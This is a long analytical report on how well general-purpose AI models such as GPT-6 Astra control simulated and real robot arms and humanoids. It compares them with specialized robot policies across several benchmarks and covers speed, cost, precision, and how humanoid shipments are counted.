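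Legged robots were harder still. No model got the simulated humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, and none got a real four-legged robot with a trained walking program around a full loop of the office corridors. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a small trash can but wrongly concluded from a crosshair on the camera image that it was out of the way, and walked the robot into it.

Anyone extrapolating from these results in July would probably have expected direct control to stay unreliable for some time.

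### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The summary at the top of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists computer use, software engineering and science among the model's strengths, but not robotics. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra's skill at 3D modeling made people wonder about robots. OpenAI had shown 3D models Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission.

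That same month, Zhang and colleagues ran Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks for a pair of arms. At the start of each attempt, they gave Astra a fixed description of the robot, including the table's height and each arm's reach, and general advice, such as using an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. They then gave it the instruction and a "recipe" from the benchmark's public wiki, which described the task and its scoring but not how to move. If the instruction was to pick up the scissors, for example, the recipe specified that the robot had to identify the right object and lift it at least 10 centimeters.

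On each turn, Astra received new camera images, wrote a short note about the scene and the reason for its next movement, and set new gripper targets through the team's control interface. Its input kept all the text from earlier turns but only the two latest sets of images. Astra had at most 100 turns and 500 simulation steps per attempt, and longer movements used more steps. It could give up, but only the simulator decided whether an attempt had succeeded.

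Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.48%. DM0.5, the best of the 40 specialized policies on the public leaderboard, succeeded in 19.34% of its attempts. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, used the same software and recipes as Astra and succeeded in 0.88% of 2,100 attempts. DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.92% of 420 attempts. The software and recipes alone therefore can't explain Astra's result.

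The leaderboard divides the tasks into five groups and gives each group equal weight. The last column shows the highest success rate among the nine specialized policies in the top ten.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best specialized policy in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Generalization, including randomized scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
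| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead depends on this mix of tasks. Without the open-ended group, DM0.5 would have led 23.7% to 20.4%. A benchmark with more tasks involving plugs and test tubes, and fewer that require interpreting instructions, would have ranked DM0.5 above Astra.

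The contrast is sharper in individual tasks. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging numbers to make the largest possible one and 40% at solving an equation, while no specialized policy exceeded 5% on either. But Astra never inserted the tubes in another task and built a tower in only 2% of attempts, while the best specialized policy on each task succeeded 59% and 79% of the time, respectively. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could identify the tile that matched its opponent's play but failed all 50 attempts, while the best specialized policy succeeded in 90%.

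The division between understanding and precision isn't absolute, though. Pushing a T-shaped block into position requires little interpretation and a fair amount of physical control, yet Astra succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the best specialized policy.

The comparison was also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun the specialized policies with the recipes. Many of those policies probably couldn't have used a page of text, but Astra still received information about the task and its scoring that they didn't.

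In one smaller experiment, the team showed Astra an example of the same task with the objects in different places. On 340 matched attempts, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example included images, and to 12.9% when it was only text. Astra may have copied positions that no longer applied, but the team couldn't confirm this. In another experiment, the team repeated eight scenes in which Astra had picked up the right object, this time interfering with its cameras or movements. It still succeeded in all eight with the images upside down, and in three when the software shifted every movement by about 10 centimeters. Eight scenes are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that Astra can correct for errors in its movements.

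Astra held the top position on RoboDojo only briefly, as Understanding Robots notes.

### Is the weakness in the model or the software?

Astra's low precision score could mean that it can't control an arm accurately, or that Zhang and colleagues' interface made accurate control too difficult. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, suspected that the interface was the problem. They started from the same official software and added changes one after another, testing each version in 111 attempts across all 42 tasks. The table gives their scores out of 100, including partial credit.

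| Version | Overall score | Precision score |
|---|---|---|
| Official software | 29.7 | 12.7 |
| Keep every image from the attempt | 34.7 | 9.4 |
| Also stop each movement after about 0.8 seconds, so that Astra gets new images sooner | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| Also report the robot's own grip readings | 39.8 | 19.7 |
| Also estimate how far away everything in the images is | 42.4 | 20.6 |
| Also let Astra calculate 3D positions with code, with no limit on turns | 50.3 | 29.1 |

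The full success rate rose from 22.5% to 43.3% without any change to Astra. Astra's final precision score was higher than DM0.5's 24.8 on the full benchmark. The short movements helped partly because they let Astra stop an arm when the path-planning software occasionally sent it swinging across the table. Depth images reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 in a set of 42 attempts. Berman and colleagues found in July that depth images made little difference to the models they tested, so Astra may be better at using them.

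These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues chose which changes to keep using the same 111 attempts as for the final score, so some changes may have survived through luck. The precision score also rose and fell by several points between versions, which suggests it is a rough estimate. But the overall improvement is large enough to show that the 22.48% score depended on the particular software used with Astra as well as on Astra itself, and that better software could nearly double it.

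Some of the weakness does seem to come from Astra itself. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) built different control software and got a success rate of 26.92% on RoboDojo. They then designed tasks with simple instructions but awkward movements, in which the arm has to shift and rotate an object at the same time and line it up exactly. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts at these tasks.

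*AgentRoboCritic* examines where such attempts go wrong, using Astra's runs on 12 benchmarks. Astra had stated its purpose before each movement, and the researchers then had it judge whether the movement had achieved that purpose. Its verdict on success or failure matched the initial human label for 79% of 400 movements, and the annotators later accepted most of the verdicts that had differed from theirs. Grasping was the most common problem on most of the benchmarks. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or too far to one side.

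Astra often recovered from failed movements, and half of its successful attempts included at least one that it later corrected. It eventually recovered from 64% of failed grasps but only 36% of failures to line up an object with its target. Having more turns didn't close this gap.

Only 0.2% of the failed movements involved the wrong object, category or order, but the judge compared each movement with Astra's stated purpose, not with the task. If the task required pressing key 3 and Astra announced and pressed key 7, the judge didn't count that as a wrong choice. The figure therefore shows that Astra acts on the choices it announces, but doesn't measure how often those choices are wrong.

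### RoboLab and the size of the lead

NVIDIA researchers Jenai Xuning Yang, Ashna Khetan and Shun Zhang tested Astra on RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks in a study called Astranomy. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts when it worked in one continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its success rate was 66.3% in a simpler setup that the researchers called "Direct Policy".

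The best specialized model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, but that figure didn't come from NVIDIA's experiment, where the two specialized models tested scored 36.8% and 28.0%. In a separate evaluation, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra scored 57.1% on the same benchmark with a standard budget and 69.2% with ten times that budget.

Astra's success rate on the same RoboLab tasks ranged from 57% to 75%, depending on who ran it and how. All four results are above 51.0%, so its lead over the specialized models of the time is more convincing here than on RoboDojo. But RoboLab is easier for Astra, since most of its objects are rigid. By early December, AMP1 had scored higher, at 86%.

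### Remembering what happened

Robots often need to remember something they can no longer see. RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 simulated tasks, tests this by having a robot count repetitions, keep track of a cube under a moving container, or copy a motion from a video. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) kept a record of the whole attempt in Astra's input, including a camera image for every 0.15 seconds of simulated time. Astra set each gripper position itself.

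Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts on RoboMME, or 92.1%. The best leaderboard entry, a policy trained on RoboMME demonstrations, scored 60.8%. On RoboDojo, however, DM0.5 was better than Astra at memory tasks. This may be because Zhang and colleagues' software discarded all but the two latest sets of images. When Wang and colleagues kept all the images on RoboDojo, Astra's memory score rose from 43.0 to 52.5.

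People scored 90.5% on RoboMME, which is within the 95% interval for Astra's result (90.1% to 93.8%), so the test doesn't establish that Astra has a better memory than people do. The tasks also differed. The 18 human participants only chose actions from a list, and software with perfect knowledge of the scene carried them out. Astra had to make the movements as well, which made its task harder in that respect. Jedlicki and colleagues also refined their setup on the test episodes, which may have raised Astra's score a little.

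Of Astra's 63 failures, 46 came from two tasks. In one, it had to push a cube onto a target and then open the gripper, and it often reported that it had finished while the gripper was still closed. In the other, it had to press a button just as a moving cube reached its target for, say, the second time. In 12 attempts, it pressed the button by accident while moving into position. In another 11, it pressed too late, even though the simulator paused while Astra worked out each movement.

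When Jedlicki and colleagues gave Astra the interface that the human participants had used, it succeeded in 77.8% of attempts. More frequent images and a corrected prompt raised this to 92.3%. The same changes raised the success rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, only from 30.8% to 31.9%. Better software evidently helps much only when the model already has the underlying ability.

The RoboMME results also cast some doubt on the idea that general models work best as planners. When another team used Astra to plan the steps for a policy trained on RoboMME, the combination scored 79.1%, 13 points below Astra alone. The two systems differed in several ways, so the policy may not explain the gap. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), which covers six kinds of robot work, found that combinations of Astra with trained policies did better overall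 in several object-handling tests. A trained policy probably helps most with contact and fine movement, which few of RoboMME's tasks emphasize.

### Four general models on RoboColiseum

If only Astra could do this, its success might be a quirk of one company's training. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, compared it with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the RoboColiseum benchmark. All four models used the same control software and received only the original instructions, with no recipes. The scores include partial credit for completed steps. The table shows the two best general models and Paimon, the specialized policy that led the ranking.

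| Track | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Paimon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 96.6 | 99.4 | 89.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 82.5 | 78.3 | 67.9 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 79.3 | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| General manipulation | 46.7 | 45.9 | 66.1 |
| Overall | 76.3 | 76.0 | 77.5 |

Sol scored 70.9 overall and Argon 66.9, although Argon ran with less reasoning than the others because it was otherwise too slow. The 0.3-point difference between Opus and Astra means little because each model attempted each case only once. By October 2026, models from three companies could control simulated robots at roughly the level of good specialized policies.

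The pattern from RoboDojo also appears without the recipes. On general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and inserting, all four general models scored between 39 and 47, while the specialized policies scored between 63 and 66. Every general model scored zero at stacking bowls, mostly because it kept failing to grip the rim. Astra scored 86 out of 100 at opening a door and 7 at clearing a desk.

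General models can also be fragile in ways that an average score doesn't show. When Huang and colleagues degraded the camera images with noise, dropped frames and a partly covered lens, Sol scored 77 points lower than it had for following instructions in normal conditions, and Opus scored 20 points lower.

Newer models have continued to improve unevenly. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 on Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test in November, compared with 46 for the original Astra, but that none of the nine models tested got any laundry into the washing machine.

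### Results on real robots

There is much less evidence from real machines, and most of it is worse. Zhang and colleagues planned to run RoboDojo's real-world tests too, but stopped after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They kept the remaining recordings as examples and published no overall success rate. Astra seemed to them to interpret the tasks more reliably than it carried them out.

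Zhou and colleagues did finish their real-world trials. Astra could reliably pick up and put down objects in simple tasks, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts overall and failed some tasks every time. It chose unsafe grips, commanded movements the arm couldn't make, and missed when lining things up. *AgentRoboCritic* includes 100 attempts at desk tasks from the evaluator Robocurve, using two real arms. Astra completed 7% of them.

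These figures come from different tasks than the simulated results, so they don't show how much performance drops in the real world. A direct comparison would need the same tasks, objects and control software in both settings. The damaged equipment is still important evidence, because a simulator can hide dangerous behavior. Pushing too hard against a table may lower the score by a few points in simulation but can break real equipment.

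### Are computer-use agents already embodied generalists?

The results above concern models connected to robots with software written for that purpose. A computer-use agent is a model that operates ordinary software through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, make the broader claim that such an agent can treat a robot as one more program, provided someone builds a screen that shows the robot's surroundings and has controls for acting in them.

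Aggarwal and Welleck base their forecast on how computer use developed. Two years earlier, models struggled to click accurately and often relied on a separate program to locate buttons. Developers then trained them on screenshots with automatically labeled buttons, let them practice in simulated software, and worked on making them faster. Now a single model writes click coordinates as ordinary text. Many robot policies still use a separate component to generate movements, and Aggarwal and Welleck expect it to become unnecessary in the same way. They expect one model eventually to write code, operate computers and control robots, because simulators can supply labeled 3D scenes and places to practice.

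To test whether the skills carry over, researchers entered one agent, running on Google's Gemini Flash models, in four competitions at workshops of a 2026 computer vision conference. They changed only the software it operated.

- In OpenSUN3D, it had to mark the part of a 3D scan that someone would touch to perform an action, such as a drawer handle. It came first.
- In MeViSv2, it had to outline the objects in a video that matched a description of their motion. It came second.
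- In DialNav, it had to find a destination by describing its surroundings to a guide and asking for directions. It came third.
- In VLNVerse, it had to move through a 3D scene to a place described in words. It came sixth.

These are good results for one agent that wasn't tuned for any of the competitions. They support the claim that skills from computer use, such as exploring and pointing accurately, carry over to 3D scenes. But none of the competitions required the agent to grip or move any objects. In the navigation tasks, it moved a viewpoint with keys and clicks, so it didn't have to control motors or keep its balance. The software also did some of the specialized work in OpenSUN3D, where a model trained on the competition's type of data proposed regions for the agent to choose from.

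In a fifth experiment, closer to robotics, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a standard vision-language model with nine billion parameters and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on the same 1,000 demonstrations of two gift-box tasks with simulated arms. The standard model, which wrote its movements as text, succeeded in 56% of 1,000 new attempts. π0.5 succeeded in 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.

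This suggests that a robot policy may not need a special component for movement, at least for robots with two arms. But the standard model had trained on demonstrations of the tasks in the test, which makes it a specialized robot policy by the usual definition, so the result isn't evidence that an agent trained only on computer use can do physical work. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that humanoids, which have many more motors, would need a more compact way of writing movements.

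Astra is arguably better evidence for their view than their own experiments are. OpenAI promoted it for computer use, but it controlled robot arms far better than its predecessor did. Its failures also show how controlling a robot differs from using a computer. A missed click doesn't move the button the way a missed grasp can move an object, so a model can become excellent at using a computer without learning much about contact, weight or slipping.

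### Does this count as the milestone?

The main argument for dating the arrival of general-purpose AI in robots to September 2026 is that Astra needed so little preparation. The testers didn't tune it for RoboDojo, RoboLab or RoboMME, and it still outscored policies built for robots on all three. They can't rule out, however, that OpenAI's training data included recordings of robots. The same model also handled navigation and several kinds of robot arm. The improvement was abrupt too, as Astra's success rate on RoboDojo was about 25 times that of GPT-5.5.

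The abruptness of this improvement is especially relevant to forecasting. Specialized policies usually improve when somebody collects more robot data, which is slow and expensive. If a general model can improve this much through training done for other reasons, progress in robots may come in unplanned jumps.

Astra failed more than three-quarters of its attempts on RoboDojo, which is a good reason not to put it to work. It is a weaker reason to deny that something changed, because the best specialized policy failed even more often and low success rates partly reflect how hard a benchmark is. Astra also succeeded in 98% of 64 attempts on LIBERO-MAX, a newer benchmark from the same family as the one on which no model exceeded 5.5% in July. These two benchmarks used different tasks and software, so comparing their scores doesn't show the exact improvement.

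The complaint about extra task descriptions is stronger because it affects the one result that made Astra famous among roboticists. RoboColiseum is the better guide because it did not provide these descriptions. In that test, the best specialized policy finished slightly ahead of every general model. The leading general models seem to have matched specialized policies in simulation. They are clearly better at working out what to do and clearly worse at difficult handling, so which kind scores higher depends on the tasks chosen.

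The most serious objection is the shortage of real-world evidence. Nearly all of Astra's good results come from simulators that pause while it computes, and its real-world trials include broken equipment and success rates of 40% and 7%. None of these studies measured success at ordinary chores in a range of unfamiliar homes, so they provide almost no evidence on whether a robot could pass the 80/80 test or meet the stricter criteria based on it.

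September 2026 is therefore a defensible date for the first time an untuned general-purpose model outscored every specialized policy on a public leaderboard for robot control in simulation. The evidence for this narrow milestone is a paper by outside researchers, and any mention of it should specify that the result was in simulation. A comparable milestone for real robots would require testing a general-purpose model and the best specialized policies on the same tasks and the same robot, with the same instructions and no pauses for reasoning.

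## Speed, cost and precision

In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra control real robot arms. Each task took Astra about half an hour and cost $16.36 in model usage, while a person took about 20 seconds.

A robot can be useful even if it is slower than a person. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* describes a purpose-built machine from the French start-up Gobano Robotics that folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry. Gobano claims a 99.5% success rate. The machine worked at 68% of a human worker's pace, so it did about 12 hours of a person's work. The tasks were different, but the gap between 12 hours and 12 minutes gives a rough idea of how far direct control was from being useful that autumn.

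Success rates don't show this gap because they don't measure time. *Introducing PhAIL*, which presents a leaderboard for robots that move goods from one bin to another, argues that companies repeating an operation thousands of times a day need to know a robot's throughput and its consistency over hundreds of runs.

### What a finished task costs

Failed attempts also take time and money, so the average time and cost per finished task are those of one attempt divided by the success rate. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) applies this to the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots. The best general model finished one in ten of them, at about 30 minutes and $115 per finished task. Each attempt therefore took about 3 minutes and cost about $12. If the model succeeded nine times in ten, a finished task would also take roughly 3 minutes and cost roughly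 $12, even if attempts got no faster or cheaper.

This calculation treats a failure as a wasted attempt that the robot can repeat. It leaves out the cost of any damage and the wages of whoever puts the objects back.

Long tasks are especially expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens (small pieces of text or image data) that Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If the model rereads the record of the whole attempt on every turn, and each turn adds the same amount to it, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the amount it reads. OpenAI's 90% discount on material the model has recently read reduces this cost.

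Models also fail more often on longer tasks. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports on LADDER, a benchmark in which models must carry out several actions in a row. On tasks with eight to ten actions, even the best models succeeded only about a third of the time. For some models, each completed task cost more than $6 on average.

### Why an arm can wait and a humanoid can't

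Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. In mid-2026, general models that skipped extended reasoning produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow by that estimate.

The gap is damaging because an upright robot is unstable, like a broom balanced on its end. If its center of mass is 70 centimeters above the floor, an uncorrected lean grows about 2.7 times larger every quarter of a second, so a lean of one degree becomes a fall in a little over a second. The robot can make about 100 corrections in that time at 83 commands a second, but at 0.4 commands a second it falls before the next command arrives, two and a half seconds later.

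An arm bolted to a table doesn't have this problem. Its motors hold it in position while the model computes, and the cup it is reaching for stays where it was, so an image from 20 seconds ago is still accurate and the delay only slows the arm down. Berman and colleagues therefore considered a stationary arm controlled by a language model already plausible for laboratory automation and light manufacturing.

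The arm loses this advantage when something else in the scene is moving. If it tips a kettle to fill a cup and then waits five seconds for its next command, the cup may overflow. The delay is also a problem when the arm has to catch a rolling can or take an object from somebody's hand.

A slow model can control a humanoid if a faster program keeps the robot upright. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test of nine models on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. The models controlled it by writing and running code, while a separate controller handled balance. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and could keep its notes and code. It then had ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and task details.

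All nine models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving any of the packages in its way. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, scoring 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit and completing 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5 points. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor.

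But the models did very badly at some ordinary chores. With another program handling balance, the main obstacle was the robot's hands. The models failed to load any laundry, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they got only five dishes into the rack. Laurente-Ticong notes that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though the testers had told them it was fragile.

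### The last millimeter

Wang Xingxing's "last millimeter" is the small error that remains after a robot has understood the task and moved almost to the right place. Some of this error comes from the cameras. A camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide covers a width of about 1.15 meters at a distance of one meter, so each pixel spans 1.8 millimeters. A model that misjudges the edge of a cup by three pixels is off by more than 5 millimeters.

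Imperfect calibration adds to the error. To turn a position in an image into a position the gripper can reach, the software needs the exact position of the camera and the exact angle of each joint. A camera knocked half a degree out of line misplaces an object a meter away by almost 9 millimeters. An error of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder shifts the end of a 70-centimeter arm by another 1.2 millimeters. Bercik, a software developer with no robotics experience, dealt with this at home by putting printed tags on the joints of a $415 arm so that a $50 webcam could locate them (*Getting out of the way*, 2026).

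The hardest part is often the moment of contact, when the gripper hides the object from the cameras. A person can feel a glass slipping and tighten their grip, but a robot without touch sensors may not detect the slip until a later image shows an empty gripper.

How much these errors matter depends on the task. A gripper that opens 8 centimeters has a centimeter to spare on each side of a 6-centimeter block, so an error of 5 millimeters is harmless. The same error would stop a tube from going into a hole one millimeter wider than the tube. This helps explain why Astra did well at arranging number tiles on RoboDojo but never inserted the tubes. It also fits the finding in *AgentRoboCritic* that most of Astra's failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed.

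Slow control makes precision harder because robots usually correct small errors by looking again and adjusting. A fast policy can do this many times while reaching for a cup. A model that takes 20 seconds per turn can also do it, but each adjustment makes the attempt longer and more expensive.

Robots may need touch less than roboticists used to think. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. The company compensated by training on more demonstrations. This works for tasks a robot has practiced, but doesn't help much with an unfamiliar lock.

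General models are also improving at precision tasks. Playground found no measurable progress on these tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but over the next three months the leading system's odds of outscoring a rival rose 21-fold. After a rise that large, a system that had been level with a rival would beat it about 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that errors became 21 times smaller.

### The same model with different software

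Robocurve's tests show how much these results can change without a new model. In one early test, Claude Fable 5 put a block into a bowl in 5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra did so in 95%. Co-founder Jay Chooi attributed the jump to Astra when speaking to Understanding Robots. Robocurve later kept Astra and changed the control software.

The new task was to stand three bottles upright with real arms. The modified software let Astra set the speed of a movement and send several commands at once, so it no longer had to produce a new response after every command. Laurente-Ticong reports that Astra went from five successes in ten attempts to ten in ten. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Counting failed attempts, the cost of each completed task had been about $329, roughly 26 times the new cost. With only ten attempts with each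 version of the software, luck could account for some of the improvement in the success rate, but it is unlikely to explain such a large drop in time and cost.

In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference on ten other tasks with real arms. Astra succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts with Robocurve's software and 29 of 30 with theirs. Their software outlines the relevant objects in each image and uses calibrated depth cameras to measure their 3D positions, so the model has less sensing to do before it sets a target.

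| GPT-6 Astra on real arms | Successes | Time per attempt | Model cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bottles, original Robocurve software | 5 of 10 | 16.6 minutes (median) | $164.34 |
| Three bottles, modified Robocurve software | 10 of 10 | 4 minutes (median) | $12.72 |
| Ten tasks, Robocurve software | 11 of 30 | not given | not given |
| Ten tasks, software by Pikus and colleagues | 29 of 30 | 6.6 minutes (mean) | $4.87 |

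Like Astra's RoboDojo score, the claim that Astra needs half an hour to do a simple task therefore applies only to Astra with a particular control interface, set of cameras and arm. It doesn't set an upper limit on what the model could do with better software. To show that one model is better than another, a tester has to run both with the same software, preferably in several versions, in case one version happens to suit a particular model.

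The results also mean that an estimate of a model's speed or cost can go out of date before its developer releases a successor. The success rate of 29 out of 30 is much higher than the real-world rates of 40% and 7% that other researchers measured for Astra. The tasks differed, so software may not explain the whole gap, but those lower rates are clearly not a fixed property of the model.

### Ways to make general models faster

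The most direct solution is faster inference, meaning the same model produces its output in less time. In the trials by Pikus and colleagues, Astra took about 19 turns of 19 seconds each. If the arm was moving for 2 seconds of each turn, a model ten times faster would shorten the turn to 3.7 seconds and the whole task to a little over a minute. That would be fast enough for some jobs with an arm, but still at least 20 times too slow to balance a legged robot.

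Another option is to put a small, fast policy on the robot and call the large model only occasionally. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a version with three models. Astra chooses a subgoal and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 carries it out. After each stretch of movement, a third model with four billion parameters checks whether the robot has reached the subgoal. The system calls Astra again only when the checker reports that the subgoal is complete or when something relevant to the task happens.

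On average, this system made 3.63 calls to Astra and took 81 seconds per attempt. For most practical jobs, the time saved might be worth the lower success rate on RoboMME (79%, compared with 92% for Astra alone).

A large model can also write a program that then controls the robot at full speed without the model. In the study by Berman and colleagues, Claude models wrote Python programs that balanced a simulated four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, long enough to show that it was stable. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that another code-writing system, CaP-Agent0, matched or beat human programmers' code on four of seven tasks.

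CaP-Agent0 repeatedly corrected its code during each attempt, which took up to 66 model calls. Without these corrections, its success rate fell from 68% to 24%. *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization* moves this work to a training period and then freezes the code. The robot succeeded 70% of the time with no corrections during the attempt. People can also read the frozen code before it runs, which they can't usefully do with the numbers in a neural network. But the code may fail in situations it doesn't cover, whereas a model that is still monitoring the attempt can change the plan.

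Code doesn't automatically solve the precision problem, either. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, recent Claude models still had difficulty moving a beach ball precisely with a robot dog. For delicate work, having the large model train a policy may be better. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes ENPIRE, an NVIDIA system in which coding agents test policies on several real robots in parallel, analyze the failures and improve the training code. The agents can be slow because they don't control the robot when it does the job.

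The fourth approach is to give a smaller model the ability. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. According to Pikus and colleagues, at least three robot systems have learned this way from a leading model's attempts. Pikus and colleagues instead trained a small model on its own successes, so that a teacher's ability wouldn't limit it.

The researchers started with Qwen 3.6, an openly available 27-billion-parameter model. In simulation, its plans identified the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. About a third were physically impossible, and others stopped the gripper above the object or moved the gripper around empty. The researchers trained the model on 40 simple simulated tasks, such as lifting and stacking, first using its own successful attempts and then by reinforcement learning,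 with partial credit for approaching, grasping and lifting an object. Afterwards, 85% of its commands were correct.

On the ten tasks with real arms, this model, ZAP, matched Astra's 29 successes in 30 attempts. It took 146 seconds and cost $0.29 per task, compared with 397 seconds and $4.87 for Astra. It also lowered a test tube into a rack, a task it had never practiced, even though no camera could see the hole at the last moment. The price comparison is somewhat tilted in ZAP's favor, because its $0.29 covers only the rent for one AI chip at $7.10 an hour, while Astra's $4.87 is what OpenAI charges customers.

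ZAP weakens the argument that only a giant model can combine broad understanding with control of a robot. At about 6 seconds per turn, it is still far too slow for balance, and its success rate fell from 74% to 56% when the researchers moved it to a simulated arm of a type it had not trained on. For arms, small models like ZAP look like the most promising of the four approaches because they improve both speed and cost without an obvious loss of accuracy. Legged robots will need a fast lower-level program for balance for the foreseeable future, whichever model directs them.

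### The case for specialized models

Companies that build robot models from scratch argue that speed and physical skill should come first, and that generality can follow from enough physical data. In August 2026, GEN-1.5 from Generalist and S1 from the start-up Skild gave this argument new support. According to Understanding Robots, both could complete a task after a single human demonstration. They used in-context learning, in which the demonstration is part of the model's input and no retraining is needed.

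GEN-1.5 also had to put a block in a bowl covered by a piece of paper, and the robot removed the paper first, though nobody had mentioned it. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, said that people in the field had worried that all such flexibility came from the language model inside a robot model, with only a thin layer of physical skill on top. He thinks GEN-1.5 shows that physical data produces real generalization too.

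The day after Generalist's announcement, Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could also deal with the paper-covered bowl, by direct control. It took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialized model. Opus 5's success weakens the claim that physical data is necessary for this kind of flexibility, but its slowness shows why a company might prefer a specialized model, which is 60 times faster and can work at close to a person's pace.

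Both August announcements were demonstrations by the developers. Specialized models tested by outsiders still have trouble following instructions. When Pikus and colleagues asked one such model, MolmoAct2, to put a Rubik's cube in a bowl, it succeeded three times out of three. When they asked it to put the cube behind the bowl, it failed all three times, often putting the cube inside instead. When they asked it to put three bananas in a bin, it kept adding more after the third.

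The better choice depends partly on how often the job repeats. At the prices Pikus and colleagues reported, repeating a typical task 100 times with Astra would cost $487 and take 11 hours, so even expensive training for a faster model could soon pay for itself. If a householder wants something done once, nobody will collect training data for it, and a slow general model may be the only system able to try.

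The distinction between general and specialized models may also be fading. By late November 2026, general models held the top two places in Playground's ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked far higher than its coding ability would predict. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to fine-tune their general models for robots, though Playground's public data can't confirm this. If so, these models no longer fit the strict definition of direct control, which requires that nobody has tuned the model's weights for robots.

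## Counting robots that do useful work

A robot is capable of a job once it passes a fair test. Adoption comes later, when people rely on robots for that job, so it needs a separate date. Most published figures are weak evidence of adoption because they include many robots that do no useful work.

### What each number includes

Production often gives the largest count of robots. Unitree built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500, according to 24 часа's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026). The undelivered robots may have been in storage, in transit or in Unitree's own laboratories.

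Shipments are more informative, but the firms that track them disagree. Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint estimated 16,000 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), and IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. Omdia attributed 4,200 to Unitree, but Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives a figure of more than 5,500.

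The gap is wider for the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. An industry report described in Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) gives more than 40,000 for China alone. Part of the difference may come from how sources define a humanoid. Unitree's figure excludes two-armed robots on wheels, which some other companies sell as humanoids. Anyone writing a forecasting question about shipments therefore has to specify which tracker's count will be used to resolve it.

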